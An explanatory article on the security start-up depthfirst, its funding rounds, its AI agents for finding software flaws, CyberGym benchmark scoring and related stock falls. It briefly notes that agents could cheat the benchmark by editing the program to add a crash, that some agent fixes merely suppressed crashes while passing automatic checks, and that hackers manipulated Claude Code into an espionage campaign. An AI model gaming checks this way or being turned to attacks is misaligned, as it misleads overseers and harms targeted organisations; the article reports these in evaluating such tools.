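# depthfirst's $80 Million Funding Round and Its AI for Finding Software Flaws

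## How software flaws are found and who pays to find them

depthfirst is a San Francisco company that sells AI agents for finding and fixing security flaws in software. It began in 2024, raised $40 million in January 2026, and on 31 March 2026 announced a further round of $80 million, only 76 days after the first. Its disclosed funding then stood at $120 million. The idea behind the money was that AI models with special training in security can do this work better and more cheaply than general-purpose models, meaning those that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build for many kinds of task. Whether that is plausible depends first on which flaws are hard to find, and why.

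### A flaw in an invoice service

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to do something the owner did not intend to allow. Take a web service through which a firm's customers download their invoices. A customer logs in, clicks on a bill, and the browser opens an address that ends in the invoice's number, 1041. The customer changes the last digit by hand and presses enter. Invoice 1042 appears, with another customer's name, address and purchases on it. The program behind the page does roughly this:

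```
show_invoice(number):
    stop unless the visitor is logged in
    return the invoice with that number
```

The fix is one more line that stops the program unless the invoice belongs to the visitor. Security engineers call this flaw an insecure direct object reference, or IDOR, and count it as a form of broken access control. *A Non-Intrusive Traffic Analysis Framework for Authorization Risk Detection and Coordinated Response* (2026) explains that a user's login session may be valid while the server fails to check how that user relates to the record. The same check can be missing from functions that change, delete, approve or export records, where the harm is greater than a leaked bill. Speakers at OWASP LA (2026), the Los Angeles chapter of a software security nonprofit, ranked this family of flaws first among the risks to APIs, the interfaces programs use to call one another.

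### Rules, fuzzers, auditors and agents

Static analysis uses rules to check source code for flaws without running the program. It works well on SQL injection, an old and common flaw in which a program puts a visitor's text directly into a database command. If the visitor types part of a command where a name should go, the database executes it. A static analyser can trace the text from the web form to the database and flag it if nothing cleans it along the way. *ABSENTIA* (2026), a paper on detecting broken access control, explains that one rule is enough because the violated property is the same in every application, so a rule written once for a programming language applies to every application written in it.

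The invoice flaw has no such path. The number does travel from the address to the database, but it is supposed to. If the program above used "product" in place of "invoice", the code would be correct, since anyone may browse a shop's catalogue. The invoice version is wrong only because the firm wants customers to see their own bills and nobody else's, which the code doesn't state anywhere. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of the software that runs AI agents, also concludes, from a different set of flaws, that the vulnerable code is indistinguishable from correct code until an auditor supplies the missing intent.

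Rules can close part of the gap. Analysers such as CodeQL and Semgrep can test whether a function contains a web framework's usual guard, and CodeQL can follow calls between functions to look for a named permission check. But the invoice program's login check is a guard, so a rule that only requires a guard will pass it. The firm could write its own rule that every invoice query must filter by customer, but it would need another rule for each other kind of record it keeps, and an employee would have to remember to write each one. In a test reported in *ABSENTIA*, CodeQL and Semgrep found none of 30 publicly disclosed access-control flaws from 25 code repositories. The paper's own system, which uses a language model to work out what a given page must guarantee in each application, found 19.

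Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of altered inputs to see which make it crash. It suits C and C++ programs that decode video or parse network traffic, because a malformed input can make them write outside their own memory. A fuzzer aimed at the invoice service would try 1042, 1043 and minus 1, but every valid number would return a normal page, so there would be no crash to report. A tester could give the fuzzer two customer accounts and a rule that neither may receive the other's records, but the tester would again be supplying the intent.

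A human auditor finds this flaw quickly, often before reading any code, by opening two accounts, swapping the numbers, and looking at what comes back. The auditor already knows that bills are private. But a large application has thousands of functions that might lack an ownership check, and going through them takes time. An audit also covers only the code as it stood that week, and a developer can delete a check the week after.

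An agent is a language model that repeatedly uses tools, such as a command line, and acts on the results. On the invoice service, an agent could read the function, compare it with neighbouring functions that do check a record's owner, start the service on a test machine, create two accounts and try the swap. The model has general knowledge of what invoices are for, which no pattern rule contains. It also makes mistakes that a simple rule does not. Many web applications check permissions in middleware, a shared layer that runs before any page's own code, and an agent that reads only the page's code will report the check as missing. *Can LLMs Detect IDORs?*, a test by Semgrep, the company behind the analyser of the same name, therefore separates cases by where the permission logic is, with categories for logic spread over several files and for checks that a framework applies implicitly.

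The OWASP LA talk described models as better at logic flaws like this one and poor at injection-type flaws, roughly the reverse of static analysis. It relied on a 2025 Semgrep experiment with models that are now several generations old, so models may no longer be poor at injection-type flaws. A more durable difference is that a static query gives the same answer every time, while model findings vary, according to slides on securing open-source software from GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site that stores much of the world's code. GitHub suggests finding a flaw by research or with a model's help, writing its pattern as a CodeQL query, and then running the query over thousands of repositories.

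An agent's performance also depends on its harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions, memory and checks. Okta's *Hunting Vulnerabilities Using Frontier Models* (2026) describes how the login company built one from the coding agents Codex and Claude Code. Okta's engineers laid out a fixed graph of steps with loops and branches, rather than simply telling an agent to look for vulnerabilities. They ran each step as a separate session and controlled which files one step passed to the next. Reviewers could follow the work on a dashboard and read the full sessions afterwards. When GitHub's security researchers used a model only to sort alerts from CodeQL, strict instructions let them verify each stage. Letting the model search freely for new kinds of flaw raised the risk of invented findings, so they designed their sequence of tasks to reduce that risk.

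### Recall and precision

Recall and precision measure how well any of these methods works. Recall is the share of a program's vulnerabilities that a system finds, and precision is the share of the system's reports that are real vulnerabilities. Suppose a program contains 10 vulnerabilities and a buyer tries three scanners on it.

| | Scanner A | Scanner B | Scanner C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 40 | 4 | 1,000 |
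| Correct reports | 8 | 4 | 10 |
| Flaws missed | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Recall | 80% | 40% | 100% |
| Precision | 20% | 100% | 1% |

If an engineer needs an hour to check each report, finding one real flaw takes five hours with Scanner A, one hour with Scanner B and 100 hours with Scanner C. A seller of Scanner C could truthfully advertise that it finds every flaw, and a seller of Scanner B could truthfully advertise that it never raises a false alarm. The buyer of Scanner B would still have six open flaws, any one of which would be enough for an attacker.

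Early results with agents were similar to Scanner A's or worse. In Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025), Claude Code, running on the model Sonnet 4, found 46 real vulnerabilities in large open-source Python applications, but only 14% of its reports were correct, or about one in seven. *ABSENTIA* found 19 flaws at 51% precision, or about one false report for every correct one. Semgrep has since tested its own model-based product on 275 cases of the invoice type that its staff labelled by hand, and reported 59.9% recall. Semgrep sells the product and chose the test, but the product still missed about two in five flaws.

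Higher recall tends to come with lower precision. depthfirst's *Introducing dfbench v1* (2026), which presents the company's own benchmark, reports that stronger models produced more findings, which gave them more chances of hitting a real flaw but also led to more false alarms. Weaker models often stopped after one or two hypotheses and scored higher on precision. One false alarm concerned a web framework that caches ready-made pages. The agent correctly established that the cache stores each page under its path alone, and it found a test file in which two applications run in one process. It concluded that one application could serve the other's pages to visitors, and reported a security hole without verifying that last step. In many of the false findings, the reasoning likewise looked sound on the code alone, but the attack needed unlikely conditions or crossed no boundary that mattered.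 Measuring recall and precision also requires a list of the real flaws, which nobody has for most software.

### Two meanings of "AI security"

depthfirst's business is the use of AI to secure ordinary software, such as web services, libraries and payment systems. depthfirst advertises that its product catches broken authorization, including IDORs, by reasoning about what a customer's code is supposed to do, and it presents this as the thing pattern-matching misses. Other companies use the phrase "AI security" for products that protect AI systems themselves. Those products might screen a chatbot's inputs for hidden instructions, stop it from revealing confidential data, or guard a model's parameters against theft. The buyers, the attacks and the tests are mostly different, and funding figures for "AI security" often mix the two. There is some overlap, because an AI agent runs on ordinary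 code, and that code can lack a permission check like any other. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* is an audit of precisely that layer.

### More code and more reported vulnerabilities

depthfirst argues that security work done by hand cannot keep pace with the growth of software, and its benchmark announcement cites GitHub and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in support. The GitHub figure is a count of commits, which are saved sets of changes to a project. In GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025), a yearly report on activity on the site, GitHub put the 2025 total at nearly 1 billion, up 25.1% on the year before. depthfirst uses the more exact 986 million.

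That figure is now badly out of date. Smith (2026), in *Coding Agents Broke Git's Scaling Math. GitHub Is Rebuilding to Keep Up*, reports that GitHub counted 7.38 billion commits in September 2026, more than five times its count for September 2025. These commits must have been counted differently from those in GitHub's published total for 2025, because a fifth of 7.38 billion is already more than that full-year total. The World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency that works with GitHub's data, gives a third count in *Software Collaboration Hits 5 Billion GitHub Commits* (2026), close to 5 billion for 2025. Growth rates within one series are therefore safer to use than totals from different series.

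Commits also overstate the growth in code. A GitHub engineer wrote on the company's blog that a human developer commits when a change is finished, whereas an agent may commit after nearly every action. Merged pull requests are a better guide. A pull request is a proposed batch of changes, and merging adds it to the project. Smith says merges rose nearly fourfold in the same year. Agents wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests in March 2026 and more than 40% in September, according to *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (EconoTimes, 2026), which drew the numbers from GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026).

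Vulnerabilities are usually counted in CVEs, which are numbered entries in a public catalogue of known flaws. NIST (2026) reports that CVE submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly one-third higher than in the same months of 2025. NIST's staff "enrich" entries by adding details such as a severity score and a list of affected products, which security teams use to decide what to repair first. They enriched nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. Since 15 April 2026, NIST has prioritized entries that meet set criteria and listed the rest without scheduling them for enrichment.

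The CVE count measures the flaws that people find and report, so it rises when more people search or their tools improve. A higher count therefore does not prove that software is getting worse. The count also omits many flaws. A firm that finds the invoice flaw in its own web service will normally fix it without reporting it to the catalogue, because no one else runs that code. depthfirst concedes that vulnerabilities without a CVE are hard to estimate.

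### Who pays, and how a venture round works

To find flaws, firms pay for staff security engineers, outside auditors and subscriptions to scanning software. Many also run bug bounties, which reward outsiders for each real flaw they report. Moxon (2025), in *Catching IDORs, Broken Authorization, and Other Logic Issues with Semgrep AI-Powered Detection*, notes that broken access control now makes up a sizable part of bounty findings, so flaws like the one in the invoice service evidently get past firms' earlier checks. Open-source projects often have no owner who pays for this work, and their maintainers handle reports in their spare time.

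A young company that sells scanning software usually spends more on staff and computing than its customers pay, and venture investors cover the difference in exchange for shares. Series A and Series B are the first and second large rounds of such funding, normally after a smaller "seed" round. By custom, a Series A funds turning a working product into a business with regular customers, and a Series B funds expanding that business, though the labels have no legal definition. One firm, the lead investor, negotiates the price and terms, examines the company most closely, usually invests the most and often takes a board seat. The other investors mostly accept the lead's terms, so even when an announcement lists many investors, only one may have examined the company closely.

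Investors express the price as a valuation of the company. If they agree that it is worth V before the round and invest R, they receive R / (V + R) of it. An $80 million round at a prior valuation of $320 million sells 20% of the company, and at $720 million it sells 10%. Announcements usually include R but omit V, so readers cannot calculate the share sold. Announcements also rarely include revenue, which private companies in the United States have no general duty to publish. Without those figures, an outsider can tell that investors thought the shares were worth buying, but not how much future success they were paying for.

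## October 2024 to January 2026: the founding, the first product and the $40 million round

depthfirst names three founders, Qasim Mithani, Daniele Perito and Andrea Michi, who started the company in 2024. Mithani, the chief executive, built developer and security products in the early days of AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. He then ran infrastructure at Databricks, whose software stores and analyses data for other firms, according to Accel (2026), a venture firm that later invested in depthfirst. Perito, the executive chairman, was a postdoctoral security researcher at UC Berkeley, led security and fraud prevention at the payment service Cash App, and co-founded Faire, an online wholesale marketplace. Michi was a research engineering lead at Google DeepMind. He worked there on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts, and depthfirst later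 used the same method to train its own security models.

In May 2025 depthfirst also listed a fourth co-founder, Jeeyoung Kim, as chief technology officer. By September 2025 Kim was no longer on the team page, and Michi had the title. The page then listed the three founders and six employees. Three of the employees had worked at Databricks, and one, a veteran of the Israeli signals intelligence unit 8200, was a security researcher. The product went on sale at about that time.

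### The Series A

On 14 January 2026 depthfirst announced a $40 million Series A. Accel led the round, joined by Alt Capital, BoxGroup, Liquid 2 Ventures, Mantis VC and SV Angel. The company also named five angel investors: Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser, Kirsten Green, Colin Evans and Logan Kilpatrick. It planned to spend the money on research and development, sales and marketing, and hiring. Neither depthfirst nor Accel disclosed the company's valuation or revenue.

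depthfirst named four customers: Lovable, Supabase, Moveworks and AngelList. Accel added Persona and wrote that the company had signed at least one new enterprise deal a week since launch, which would make roughly a dozen. Both quoted AngelList's head of security, but with different figures. In depthfirst's release he credited the product with doubling the efficiency of his security engineers, which would halve the time they need for the same work. Accel reported that it had cut their load by 70%, which would mean more than tripling their efficiency.

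depthfirst also claimed that its agents find eight times as many real vulnerabilities as traditional static analysis tools, with 85% fewer false positives. If an older tool had reported 5 real flaws and 100 false alarms, depthfirst would then have reported 40 and 15, and precision would have risen from 5% to 73%. But the company did not identify the tools, the code or the counts behind the two ratios, so they give neither its precision nor its recall. The factor of eight also depends heavily on which flaws the code contained. On access-control flaws like those in the *ABSENTIA* test, where CodeQL and Semgrep found nothing, a single find would beat them by any multiple. On code full of SQL injection the advantage could be small.

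The trade press did not test the eightfold figure, so all published versions of it come from depthfirst. Arghire's *Depthfirst Raises $40 Million for Vulnerability Management* attributed the figure to the company, while SiliconANGLE's *Depthfirst secures $40M to expand agentic approach to software security* (2026) repeated it as fact.

### One flaw's path through the product

The product is called General Security Intelligence. The steps below come from a description depthfirst published in mid-2026, and some may be newer than the Series A. In January the company advertised detection, triage and ready-to-merge fixes, but did not mention attacks on a running application or replays after a fix.

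Suppose the firm with the faulty invoice service connects its code repository. Several language models read the code in parallel, for hours, and build what depthfirst calls a component graph. It maps how data moves through the application, which services call one another, and which outside libraries they use. For the invoice page, the map would show a number going from the web address to the database and an invoice coming back. The firm can also supply the missing intent by describing the service in plain language, for example as one that holds bills only the customer concerned may see.

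An agent using this map could notice that the invoice page has no ownership check and suspect a flaw. The system then works out what an attacker would need to exploit it. In this case, the attacker would need an account and another customer's invoice number, which is easy to guess.

The system then attacks the running application. For example, it would log in as one user and request another user's invoice. depthfirst promises that only findings it can trigger with such an attack reach the customer's queue. This should raise precision, because if an agent had overlooked a permission check in the middleware, its attack would fail. It may also lower recall, because some real flaws appear only in unusual states, such as while a refund is pending. If the test application is never in that state, the attack will fail and the customer will not hear of the flaw.

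For each confirmed vulnerability, the system writes a pull request in the style of the surrounding code. In the invoice service, the pull request would add the missing ownership check, and a developer would review and merge it. The system then repeats the original attack and closes the finding only if the attack fails. This test would catch a fix that never reached the live service. It would not catch the same missing check in a second function that lets customers download the invoices as PDFs, because the original attack doesn't use that function.

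Public evidence for these steps is uneven. The best early example of detection concerns OpenClaw, an open-source assistant whose users give it access to their messages and computers. In depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), a company researcher reported that the product had found a critical vulnerability in OpenClaw's code. The researcher investigated it and combined it with a second vulnerability, found by hand, into an attack that needed one click from the victim. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the severity 8.8 out of 10. According to the entry, OpenClaw took a server address from a web link, connected to that server without asking the user, and sent it a token, a secret string that grants access. This causes no crash, so a fuzzer would probably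 have missed it.

The OpenClaw case supports the claim that the product can find serious flaws in real code. It is weaker evidence that the product can prove those flaws automatically, because a person built the working attack. depthfirst only asserts that the later steps work. It does not report what share of fixes developers merge unchanged, or how often a replay shows that a fix has failed.

### What CyberGym measures

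In January depthfirst also advertised a 90% gain on CyberGym, and it had published a detailed account of the experiment behind this figure. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from UC Berkeley, collected 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes such projects, had found them all, and the projects' developers had since fixed them.

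In the standard task, an agent receives the code from before the fix and a short description of the flaw. In one description, a module does not properly check the length of uncompressed data, so the program can write beyond the memory set aside for it. The agent must produce a proof of concept, an input that triggers the flaw. It can submit an input, see whether the program crashes, and try again.

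The benchmark scores attempts automatically. It runs the input on the program before and after the fix, using sanitizers, which are extra checks that crash a program as soon as it misuses memory. An attempt succeeds if the old version crashes and the fixed version does not, which shows that the input triggered the described flaw rather than another one. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which human experts needed about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from public reports. In their first tests, the best systems succeeded about 20% of the time.

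This standard task is called Level 1. At Level 0 the agent gets no description and must search the code for a flaw, while Levels 2 and 3 add more information, such as the location of the crash or the developers' fix. A Level 1 score therefore measures how well an agent can prove a flaw that someone else has already found. The benchmark also covers only memory errors, mainly in C and C++ programs, so it does not test for missing permission checks like the one in the invoice service.

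### How depthfirst reached 53%

depthfirst's *Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem* describes an experiment from autumn 2025, after the release of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and before that of Claude Opus 4.5 in November. The company used about 1,370 of the CyberGym tasks and left out some 130 whose programs came in a less convenient format. Its engineers developed their system on 50 tasks and kept the other 1,320 or so for a final test.

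| Version of the system | Tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | about 22% |
| Basic agent with OpenAI's GPT-5 | 50 | 30% |
| Added: an explanation of the test setup | 50 | almost 38% |
| Added: editing and recompiling the program | 50 | about 41% |
| Added: a separate instrumentation agent | 50 | 48% |
| Added: subagents for small jobs | 50 | about 51% |
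| Final system | about 1,320 | about 53% |

The explanation added nearly eight points because it corrected a mistaken assumption. The basic agent would write a plausible input, see no crash, assume the test was broken, and stop. After the engineers told it that the program ran with sanitizers and would crash if given the correct input, the agent kept revising its guesses.

The agent also could see only whether the program had crashed, whereas a human programmer would follow the data through the program to find where the input went wrong. depthfirst tried two standard aids, but reports on which lines of code had run were too noisy, and the debugger gdb was too unwieldy for a language model to use reliably. The engineers then let the agent insert messages into the source code, recompile the program and read what it printed. This added only about three points, because the agent mostly ignored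 the option and kept making quick guesses.

They therefore gave the job to a separate instrumentation agent, which traces the data from the program's entry point to the flawed code and adds messages along the way. It passes the modified program to the main agent with a summary of the conditions that a successful input must meet. The success rate rose to 48%, and the main agent also recompiled more often afterwards. Subagents, which handle small jobs such as finding every call to a certain function, added another three percentage points. They report only the result, so the details do not fill up the main agent's limited working memory.

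The engineers also installed common command-line tools in advance, because the agent had wasted effort trying to install them itself, and let it test up to 50 candidate inputs at once. The agent could edit the program and might therefore cheat by adding a crash, so depthfirst checked every final input against the unmodified test.

The sizes of the individual gains are uncertain. Each of the 50 development tasks is worth two percentage points, so a three-point gain means one or two more flaws found, which could be chance. The overall result is much more reliable. The final system scored slightly higher on the 1,320 tasks it had not been developed on than on those 50, so the engineers had evidently not just tuned it to the development tasks. The company did not publish the intermediate versions' scores on the larger set, which would have shown how much each change contributed.

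### What "90%" referred to

The 90% is a relative improvement. Anthropic had reported about 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 53% is roughly 1.9 times that, a difference of 25 percentage points. Part of the difference came from the choice of model, since depthfirst's basic agent already reached 30% with GPT-5. The relative gain over that 30% is about 77%, although the 30% was measured on the smaller set of tasks.

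depthfirst added a caveat in a footnote. Because it had built the system specifically for CyberGym, the score "isn't one-to-one comparable to more generic agent submissions". The caveat was lost in the publicity for the Series A. Accel described the gain as one over "comparable systems", and depthfirst's own release as one over the company's "previous benchmarks", although the 28% was Anthropic's score. The release also credited "the company's model", whereas the system ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.

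The CyberGym experiment showed that a specialised harness could get far more out of a general-purpose model than a basic harness could. This supports depthfirst's engineering, but the experiment did not test a specialised model. It therefore provides little evidence about whether depthfirst would benefit from training its own models, which was the idea behind the later $80 million round.

### From 53% to above 90%

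depthfirst's lead over the general-purpose models soon shrank. In November 2025 Anthropic reported 50.63% for Claude Opus 4.5, based on one attempt at each of 1,505 tasks and averaged over five runs. With one new model, Anthropic had raised its own score by about 23 points, nearly as much as the 25 by which depthfirst had beaten the old one.

depthfirst added a note on Opus 4.5 to its account of the experiment. It argued that better models and better harnesses are additive, and that its system could simply adopt the new model. This is plausible for some of its changes. Any model would benefit from seeing what happens inside the program, for instance. But a stronger model may also need less help, in which case the gains would only partly add up. A run of the same harness with Opus 4.5 would have measured this, and depthfirst did not report one.

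Scores kept rising in 2026. *CyberGym*, a page of notes on Anthropic's results, lists 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. In April, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations, scored 83.1%. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and also put the model ahead of the trend since early 2025, by roughly seven months.

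depthfirst had attributed some of the 47% of tasks it failed in 2025 to faults in the benchmark, some to agents that triggered a different flaw from the one described, and the rest to real weaknesses in its system. Mythos Preview later scored 30 points higher on a slightly different set of tasks, so most of the 47% must have been solvable.

Microsoft then took the lead with its own harness, MDASH, which coordinates more than 100 specialised agents running on several models. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) reported a score of 88.45% in May. Like depthfirst, Microsoft concluded that the lasting advantage was in the system around the model. Axios' *Microsoft unveils new cyber model, agentic security tools to fight hackers* (2026) reported that Microsoft announced a score of 95.95% in July. The new version of MDASH combined GPT-5.4 with MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, Microsoft's first security model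 trained in-house.

That score depended on a generous way of counting. In a clarification dated 13 August, Suleyman and Gallot (2026), in *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH*, gave three scores for the system:

| What counts as a success | Score |
|---|---|
| The input crashes the program through any flaw, including an unknown one | 96% |
| At least one of the submitted inputs triggers a known flaw in the benchmark | 90.4% |
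| The agent chooses a single input, and it triggers the known flaw | 86.3% |

The strictest rule dates from July 2026, and CyberGym's public leaderboard lists the 86.3% figure. The same system scores nearly ten points higher under the loosest rule than under the strictest, a larger difference than the gap between many competitors. The rule also affects how much a harness gains from tools like depthfirst's batch tester. Submitting 50 candidates helps a great deal if success by any one of them counts, but less if the agent must pick one.

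### Why depthfirst stopped recommending the test

Later in 2026, depthfirst argued in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* that the standard task was saturated, meaning that its scores no longer separated good systems from better ones. Several companies were by then claiming scores above 90%. depthfirst reasoned that developers optimise their systems for any fixed, public set of tasks, so the top scores bunch together.

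It also argued that a benchmark can be saturated well below 100%. Some of the remaining CyberGym failures come from descriptions that do not match the fix, from quirks of the test programs, or from inputs that trigger a different real flaw. The gap between 90% and 95% may therefore reflect how well a system suits the benchmark rather than how well it would protect a customer. Microsoft's three scores support this argument, since a rule change moved one system's score by more than five points.

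depthfirst had an obvious interest in retiring CyberGym, because its 53% score had fallen far behind and it was preparing its own benchmark, dfbench. Its objection to Level 1 still holds, because security teams seldom start with a description of the flaw. depthfirst wanted tests that require an agent to find an unknown vulnerability, judge whether an attacker can reach it, prove it, fix it, and check that the fix breaks nothing else. It also wanted the tests to count false positives, which CyberGym's success rate leaves out.

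depthfirst pointed to CyberGym-E2E, a successor from the same Berkeley group, as a step in this direction. It has 920 tasks from 139 projects and covers discovery, proof and repair, though depthfirst noted that its range of programming languages and types of flaw is still limited. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) reported that, in the benchmark's first results, a small fraction of the agents' fixes merely added a guard where the program had crashed and left the underlying defect in place. These fixes passed every automatic check and counted as successes. depthfirst's replay could miss the same problem, since a guard that stops the original attack is enough to close the finding.

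## 31 March 2026: the terms of the $80 million round and the case made for it

depthfirst (2026) announced its Series B on 31 March 2026. Meritech Capital, a venture firm, led the $80 million round. Forerunner Ventures and The House Fund invested for the first time, while Accel, BoxGroup, Liquid 2 Ventures, Alt Capital and Mantis VC returned from the Series A. Forerunner already had a connection to the company, because its founder, Kirsten Green, was one of the angel investors in January. SV Angel joined the Series A but does not appear among the returning investors. The company did not present its list as complete, so SV Angel may still have taken part.

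depthfirst gave three uses for the money: training security models for new domains, enlarging its AI research team, and winning more large corporate customers. Fenwick, the law firm that represented the company in the deal, lists the same amount, investors and purposes. The stated total of $120 million is exactly the sum of the two rounds, so any earlier seed money must either be part of the $40 million or have stayed private.

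The company probably did not need the cash to stay in business. It would have had to spend more than $500,000 a day to use up $40 million in 76 days, and its team page had listed nine people the previous September. But since January it had made model training its first priority, and training can require a great deal of computing.

depthfirst did not disclose its valuation, its revenue or the share of the company it sold, or say whether Meritech took a board seat. The trade press did not fill the gaps. Neither SiliconANGLE's *Depthfirst raises $80M to expand AI-native security platform and train domain-specific models* (2026) nor Arghire, in *Depthfirst Raises $80 Million in Series B Funding*, gave a valuation or a revenue figure, and neither number appears to have become public by early December 2026.

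### The argument for the round

depthfirst's case began with a change in how people write and attack software. Companies release code faster than they can check it, attackers use AI to find the flaws, and older security tools cannot keep up. AI will therefore disrupt those tools, and the winners will be companies that train their own security models instead of renting general-purpose ones.

The announcement offered no figures for its claim about faster code. GitHub's data later supported part of it, since merged pull requests rose nearly fourfold in the year to September 2026. But that count covers only how much code developers add. AI can also review code, so the increase does not by itself mean that more code goes unchecked. To show that, depthfirst would have needed a measure of review, such as the share of changes that a person or tool examines before release.

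The announcement also gave no example of an attacker using AI, although a well-known one was available. In November 2025 Anthropic said that hackers had manipulated Claude Code into carrying out much of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. According to PYMNTS's *Concerns About AI Model Capabilities Drive Down Cybersecurity Stocks* (2026), Anthropic called it the first confirmed case in which an agent handled most of the steps that human hackers normally perform. The case is good evidence that attackers use AI, but weaker evidence that defenders need a scanner like depthfirst's, because intruders can break in without finding a new flaw in an organisation's code, for example by using stolen passwords or badly configured servers.

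The claim about older tools is the best supported of the three, though again mostly by work outside the announcement. *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also states that rule-based analysis often overlooks complex flaws, and the *ABSENTIA* test is a concrete example. depthfirst's own evidence was a hard-to-interpret claim about recall and a remark about share prices.

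All three claims, if true, justify buying an AI tool, but Anthropic and OpenAI were already offering their own. Only the claim about training is a reason to choose depthfirst instead. Andrea Michi, the chief technology officer, argued that a company that controls training can optimise for finding and verifying vulnerabilities. He said the resulting model can be cheaper, better at the task and "more responsive to continued investment" than a general-purpose one. Qasim Mithani, the chief executive, added that few security teams have the specialised data, security-specific evaluations and post-training expertise this requires.

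The announcement did offer evidence for this claim. On the same day, depthfirst introduced its first security model, dfs-mini1, and reported that the model had beaten leading general-purpose models on a smart contract test at 10 to 30 times lower cost. It also reported early internal results on other security tasks, which it called "preliminary evidence" that the training method carries over to them. SiliconANGLE repeated the claim but omitted the word "preliminary".

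Training its own model saves a company money only if it runs enough scans to recover the training cost. Suppose a scan costs $100 with a rented model and $5 with the company's own, and training costs $1 million. Each scan then saves $95, so the company recovers the training cost after about 10,500 scans. It has to run them before a newer general-purpose model overtakes its own, or else train again. Anthropic's jump of about 23 points on CyberGym in autumn 2025 suggests that a model can be overtaken quickly. A cheap model that misses serious flaws would also not be worth its cost, however many scans the company ran. depthfirst published neither its training costs nor its number of scans, so outsiders cannot do this calculation with real figures.

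The announcement left out another reason to own a model. A company that rents one from Anthropic or OpenAI pays a competitor, which sets the price and decides who gets access. A week after the round, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. For a security company outside that group, its own model would be useful even if it were somewhat worse than the best one.

The investors quoted praised different things. Sara Ittelson of Accel, which already owned shares, praised depthfirst for building both the product and "the intelligence underneath it". Arsham Memarzadeh of Meritech, the new lead investor, praised the team's mix of research and security experience and its fit with what customers need. He did not mention the cost advantage or the model. Meritech therefore did not publicly endorse the claim about training, though quotes in a press release are a poor guide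 to why a firm invested.

### The share-price falls of February and March

Mithani said "recent public-market reactions" suggested investors were starting to see that AI would disrupt older security products. He did not say which share-price moves he meant, but two episodes fit his description, both set off by Anthropic.

On Friday 20 February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Code Security, a tool that scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and proposes fixes. Shares in security companies fell that day and again on Monday 23 February. On 26 March *Fortune* reported that Anthropic had accidentally exposed draft documents about an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, and the shares fell again the next day. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new AI security tool sends cybersecurity stocks tumbling* and VPNCentral's *Cybersecurity stocks slide after report says Anthropic is testing a more powerful* (2026)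 both took their figures from Bloomberg. The figures for 23 February and for JFrog, which sells tools for managing software components, come from CSIS.

| Trading day | News | Falls |
|---|---|---|
| 20 February | Anthropic releases Claude Code Security | JFrog nearly 25%, SailPoint 9.4%, Okta 9.2%, Cloudflare 8.1%, CrowdStrike 8% |
| 23 February | First trading day after the release | CrowdStrike, Datadog and Zscaler about 11%, Fortinet and Okta about 6%, SentinelOne about 5%, Palo Alto Networks about 3% |
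| 27 March | *Fortune*'s report on Claude Mythos | CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler more than 5% each, Cloudflare 3.4% |

Together, the two February falls took about 18% off CrowdStrike's share price. The Global X Cybersecurity ETF, a fund that holds shares in many security companies, lost 4.9% on 20 February and 4.5% on 27 March, by which time it was down more than 21% for the year. Geopolitical tension and weak consumer sentiment also pushed down the wider American market on 27 March, which explains some of the fund's loss that day. Shares fell again in April after Anthropic announced who would get Mythos Preview, according to CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration*, but that fall came too late to be the one Mithani meant.

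The February episode is more likely than the March fall to have influenced the round itself. Investors usually negotiate a deal of this size for weeks, and the March fall came only four days before the announcement.

Several analysts thought the market had overreacted. CSIS argued that investors had confused tools that check code before release with tools that protect running systems. CrowdStrike, for example, mainly sells software that detects intruders on computers already in use, which Claude Code Security does not do. Share prices recovered somewhat in the following days. In March, the bank Berenberg estimated that the kind of code security Anthropic offers makes up about 1.2% of the cybersecurity market, according to Sharecast News' *US cybersecurity stocks slide on leaked details of new Anthropic AI model* (2026). Berenberg called the wider sell-off harsh, though it saw bad news for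 Tenable, Qualys and Rapid7, which help firms manage known vulnerabilities.

Forrester's *Claude Code Security Causes A SaaS-pocalypse In Cybersecurity* described the February reaction as both accurate and excessive, and JFrog's fall as the clearest signal. CSIS said the core businesses of Veracode, Checkmarx, Snyk and Black Duck were most at risk. These companies sell the code scanners that depthfirst wants to replace, but the reported share falls include none of them. The falls therefore mostly reflected investors' views of companies that depthfirst does not compete with directly.

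The falls in share prices are also awkward evidence for depthfirst, because investors sold after announcements by Anthropic, which makes a general-purpose model. If investors were right that Claude threatened older security companies, it also threatened a start-up selling code scanning. SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity stocks drop after Anthropic debuts Claude Code Security* (2026) describes a tool that maps how an application's components interact and how data moves between them, which closely resembles depthfirst's component graph. OpenAI had introduced a similar product, Aardvark, about four months earlier. Mithani's answer was that winning in security would take models made for security, but the share prices do not support that half of his argument.

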